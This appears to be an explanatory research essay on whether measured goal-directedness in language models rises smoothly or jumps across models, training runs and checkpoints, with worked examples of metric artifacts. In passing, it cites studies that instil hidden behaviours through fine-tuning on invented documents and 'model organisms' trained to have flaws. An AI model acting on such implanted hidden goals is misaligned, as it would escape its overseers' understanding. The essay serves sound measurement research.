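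None of this makes an agent safer, since an agent can do as much harm pursuing an imposed purpose as any other. It matters more for AI welfare, where people might otherwise treat a high score as evidence that a system has interests.

In *Representation and Agency* (2026), Shea also suggests that a system becomes more of an agent as it gets better mechanisms for keeping its representations consistent and its behaviour unified in purpose. Measures of consistent preferences and goal drift come closest to capturing this, but they measure only how unified the behaviour is, not the mechanisms behind it. Two agents could have the same low drift score even if one checked its goal before every step and the other had never encountered a distraction.

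## Whether the scores rise smoothly from model to model

To show that goal-directedness grows smoothly, researchers would have to apply one measure, on an unchanged scale, to many models in order of training compute or release date. The error bars would also have to be small enough for a jump to be visible. If a score rose from 0.4 to 0.8 over eight models, steady growth would add about 0.06 per model, while a sudden change might add 0.3 between two neighbours. With an uncertainty of ±0.1 on each score, the difference between two scores is uncertain by about ±0.14, so we would notice a jump of 0.3 but not one of 0.1. With only two or three models, a gradual rise and a jump look the same.

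No published series for any of the measures seems to meet all these conditions. The last row of the table comes closest to the right design, though it isn't a measure of goal-directedness.

| Measure | Language models scored | Ordered by | Trend | Would a jump show? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction score | 8 | The score itself | No close relation to capability | No |
| Grid-world scores | 1 | – | – | No |
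| Probability of being an agent | None | – | – | No |
| MEG | None | – | – | No |
| Error-incoherence | Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters | Size | Falls on easy questions, flat or rising on hard ones | Only a large one |
| Preference cycles (Wang and colleagues) | 20 | Capability index | Fewer cycles | Doubtful |
| Preference ladders (Ajayi and colleagues) | 3 sizes of GPT-5.4, among others | Size | Up, then down | No |
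| Goal drift | 4, then several newer ones | Release | Newer models drift less | No, the formula changed |
| Cooperation in games (Affonso) | 25 | Generation | Opposite directions | Yes, a large one |

Everitt and colleagues order the eight models in their charts by score on the Cognitive Effort task, so a rise from left to right is not evidence that scores increased over time. The two best models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were the newest tested from their developers, which weakly suggests an increase over time. But the study included only two models from Anthropic and three from Google.

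The 20 models in the preference study by Wang and colleagues range widely, from 12 to 57 on a general capability index. The correlation between this index and how often a model's preferences form cycles was −0.67 for a set of questions that the models could choose to answer. But a correlation doesn't show whether a change is gradual. If the ten weakest of 20 evenly spaced models all had one value and the ten strongest all had another, the correlation would be 0.87 in magnitude, even though the whole change happens in a single step.

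Some of the trend also comes from models that tend to favour options in a certain position. Without the most biased models, the correlation weakened to −0.60 for the questions. For a set of work tasks it was only −0.25 across 13 models, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered results because inconsistent choices are incoherent whatever causes them. That fairly describes the models' behaviour, but a model that stops favouring option A hasn't necessarily become more committed to any goal.

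Different measures might even move in opposite directions. In the same study, more capable models were more likely to choose the shorter version of a task when it was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative. Measuring a block for the tenth time is also tedious, so a model could become more consistent in its preferences but less willing to do dull work for a goal somebody gave it.

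### How a metric creates or hides a jump

The debate over whether scores jump from model to model began with capabilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that many of these jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric.

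Suppose that a model's chance *p* of getting each token right rises smoothly with size. If the metric gives credit only when all *L* tokens of the answer are right, then:

accuracy ≈ *p*^*L*

The same applies to an agent with a 50-step task in which any mistake is fatal:

| Reliability per step | Average number of correct steps | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 45 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 47.5 | 8% |
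| 0.99 | 49.5 | 61% |

The number of correct steps rises by a tenth, while the success rate goes from almost zero to more than half. A small test makes the change look even sharper, because an agent with a 0.5% success rate has an 86% chance of failing all 30 attempts and seeming to lack the ability altogether.

This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the agent never recovers from one. Agents sometimes recover, as when the agent in the block world put down the wrong block and picked up the right one. If an agent with a reliability of 0.90 caught half of its mistakes in time, its effective reliability would be 0.95 and it would succeed about 15 times as often. An agent that learned to check its work could therefore appear to gain ability suddenly.

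Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on arithmetic problems, using OpenAI's GPT-3 family. The ability to multiply two-digit numbers or add four-digit ones seemed to appear suddenly when they counted only fully correct answers, but performance improved smoothly when they counted the wrong tokens in the same answers. After generating more test questions, they also found that even the smallest models got more answers fully right than chance would predict.

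Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. More than 92% of the jumps that earlier researchers had identified there appeared under just two metrics. One gives credit only for an exact match with the right answer, and the other only if the model gives the right option the highest probability. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared under a score that uses the probability itself. The researchers also created a jump on purpose by taking image networks whose errors shrank smoothly with size and counting only the images whose error was below a cutoff.

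Several scores of goal-directedness can change a lot when behaviour changes only a little. The probability that a system is an agent does this because it combines evidence from every step. Suppose we watch a mouse for 100 rounds, with a coin toss as the only rival explanation, and average over all error rates as Orseau and colleagues do. The probability that the mouse is an agent is 17% if it gets the cheese 55 times and 92% if it gets it 65 times. A series of slowly improving mice would seem to turn into agents quite suddenly, and watching each one for longer would make the change sharper.

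The preference ladders are another all-or-nothing test, because a single dip counts as a failure. GLM-4.5 Base, a model trained only to predict text, passed 10.1% of the time. GLM-4.5 Hybrid, a version with further training, passed 79.5% of the time without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues also measured how closely a curve that never changes direction fits each model's choices. On this graded score, Hybrid did no better than Base, with 0.957 compared to 0.964.

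Part of the jump probably comes from a change in method. The researchers read the base model's preferences from its probabilities, which almost never tie exactly, so a tiny dip is enough to fail. They scored the other model on 20 actual choices per comparison. This can give the same result at several steps in a row, which counts as a pass.

A metric can also hide a jump. The utility functions that Zhou and Ackerman fitted predicted more than 90% of held-out choices both for a model with 9 billion parameters and for much larger ones, with almost the same accuracy. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured how often models' preferences avoid cycles, and even the lowest score was 0.957 out of 1, from a model with 8 billion parameters. Scores this close to the maximum have almost no room to rise, however much later models change. Averaging can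 hide a jump too. If 50 skills each appear suddenly but at different model sizes, their average rises smoothly.

### Jumps that survive a smoother metric

Later work has found some jumps that a better metric doesn't remove, a possibility Schaeffer and colleagues had not ruled out. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes a reply by Du and colleagues, who found that on certain tasks an ability appears only once a model's training loss falls below a threshold, even with continuous metrics. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of small models' output, such as word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same point in training. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others.

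*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that chance in training can affect whether scores rise smoothly in any series of models. The researchers trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, repeating the training hundreds of times from different random starting points. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, with some models generalising well to the longer numbers and others badly. The share of successful runs grew gradually with model size, but with only one run at each size, scores could jump suddenly or rise smoothly by chance.

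The clusters remained when a continuous measure of error replaced accuracy. There was also one real threshold, in the number of layers. No single-layer model could generalise to longer numbers, however wide it was, and successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers. Most runs succeeded only at larger sizes, so a jump in one series of models doesn't show where the ability first became possible.

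Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in a language model. They randomly reset parts of the final layers of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters and trained it further, repeating this 80 times. When a tenth of the training data came from MMLU, the models split into a group that couldn't answer in the multiple-choice format and a group that could. The version with 1.5 billion parameters consistently learned the format.

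Goal-directedness might behave in the same way. Suppose that some training runs produce a model with a score of 0.3 and others a model with a score of 0.9, and that the chance of the higher score rises steadily over five model sizes:

| Chance of a score of 0.9 | Average score over many runs | Score of a single run |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.36 | 0.3 or 0.9 |
| 30% | 0.48 | 0.3 or 0.9 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.3 or 0.9 |
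| 70% | 0.72 | 0.3 or 0.9 |
| 90% | 0.84 | 0.3 or 0.9 |

The average score across training runs grows smoothly, but no individual model has an intermediate score. Large models are too expensive to train repeatedly, so outsiders usually see one run of each. A developer that expected the next model to score slightly higher than the last could get one that scored three times as high. More tests of the same model would not reveal this risk, because the variation is between training runs.

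### Ratios that jump or stand still

Because the fraction score is a ratio, it also misses jumps in which actual and attainable performance rise by the same factor. Suppose one model could build towers 0.5 cm taller than random choice would, and builds them 0.4 cm taller. Its successor could build them 2 cm taller, and builds them 1.6 cm taller. Both score 0.8, although the second model gains four times as much height by pursuing the same goal. For someone worried about what a goal-directed system could do, that increase might be the most important change in the series.

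The fraction can also change when the agent's behaviour in the task doesn't. If a new model could do twice as well as the old one but performs the same, its score is half as high. Everitt and colleagues intended this, since the new model leaves more of its ability unused. But on a chart it would look like a drop in goal-directedness, even though only the result of a separate test had changed.

Measurement errors distort the scores of weak models most. If attainable performance exceeds random by only 0.2, an error of 0.1 in the actual return shifts the score by 0.5. If it exceeds random by 2, the same error shifts the score by 0.05. Underestimating attainable performance also distorts the score more than overestimating it by the same amount. Suppose a model's actual advantage over random is 0.1 and its attainable advantage is 0.2, so its true score is 0.5. Underestimating the attainable advantage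 by 0.1 gives a score of 1, while overestimating it by 0.1 gives 0.33. The least capable models, at the start of a series, will therefore tend to have the most erratic scores, and a jump there is the hardest to trust.

As in the earlier example of block heights, error-incoherence can rise just because bias shrinks faster than variance. In a series of models, this can look like a sudden change. Suppose the variance stays at 0.5 while the squared bias falls tenfold with each new model:

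| Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.83 |

The third model is exactly as erratic as the first. Hägele and colleagues avoid this problem by also fitting separate trends to bias and variance. For the fraction score, one could likewise plot the actual, attainable and random returns next to the ratio.

Each of these scores can take any value within its range, but this does not show that goal-directedness grows continuously from model to model. Real models could skip the intermediate values, and only scoring a series of models can show whether they do.

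### Checkpoints and generations

No one seems to have tracked the fraction score, MEG or the probability of being an agent across a language model's training checkpoints. Researchers have come closer to doing this for the consistency of preferences.

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) uses a score called μ-decisiveness. It is the average of |2*P* − 1| over all pairs of outcomes, where *P* is the probability of choosing one outcome over the other under the fitted utility function. The score is 0% if every choice is a coin toss and 100% if every preference is certain. In the earlier example of the car, the horse and the kayak, the probabilities of 76%, 76% and 92% give a score of 63%.

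| Model | Parameters | Unmodified | After fine-tuning on invented documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | 65.3% | 33.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 84.8% | 41.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 67.7% | 56.8% |

The unmodified scores don't follow the order of model size, which is a poor guide here anyway because DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses only some of its parameters for each token. The last column is more informative. To instil a hidden behaviour, such as a concern for animal welfare, the researchers trained the models on documents that described it. This training cut Llama's score by 43 points, more than twice the original gap between Llama and Qwen.

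Training the same kind of update on the model's earlier, text-prediction version and then adding it to the finished model did much less damage. Llama's score fell only to 73.3%. So the consistency of a model's preferences depends on the order of its training as well as the amount, and two models trained with the same compute could score very differently.

The forum post *your model organisms might be fried* also reports mixed results. Within a family, more capable models had more coherent preferences. Across families, coherence scores also rose with capability, but not consistently among the most capable models. Most models that researchers had deliberately trained to have some flaw scored much lower than the original models.

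*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) is a checkpoint study of a different property, valence, which is how good or bad a state is. The researchers pushed the internal activity of OLMo-2-32B along a direction associated with valence and measured how strongly this affected the model's choices. They tested four stages: after text prediction, after training on example answers, after direct preference optimization, and in the finished model. The effect increased markedly at the preference stage, although the direction had barely changed since text prediction.

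This suggests that a model may represent something long before it acts on it, and that one stage of training can produce most of the change. But four checkpoints are too few to tell whether the effect grew gradually during the preference stage or appeared at some point within it. The researchers also tested every stage on text written by the finished model, which the earlier versions might not have produced themselves.

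A disposition can change abruptly between releases. In Affonso's games, cooperation rose by 28 percentage points from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash. Affonso ran between 56 and 616 trials of the cooperation games per model, which gives a margin of error of roughly 4 to 13 points. Even if both models had the smallest sample, chance would be unlikely to explain a rise this large. But the releases differ in many ways besides compute, so the series can't show what caused the change.

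A series of goal-directedness scores could copy the design of *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026), which gives the same public test to models from four years of releases, for a few dollars per model or less. In one test, adding "right?" to the end of a statement moved models' agreement with it by up to 32 percentage points. The tag tended to increase agreement in older models and reduce it in newer ones. An average over all the models could have hidden this difference, because the two effects partly cancel out.

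The propensity battery by Romero and colleagues could supply a fixed scale, since it uses the same annotated questions to place every model between −3 and +3 on each propensity. Researchers would also have to keep the system prompt fixed, because Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that most of the models they tested reliably shifted along such scales when told to.

The block-world tasks would suit this kind of series too, because the code is public and a program does the scoring. One could run them on every published checkpoint of an open model, starting with the first that can follow the instructions. A base model that can't yet issue a valid command would fail both the task and its subtasks, so its fraction would be close to 0 ÷ 0.
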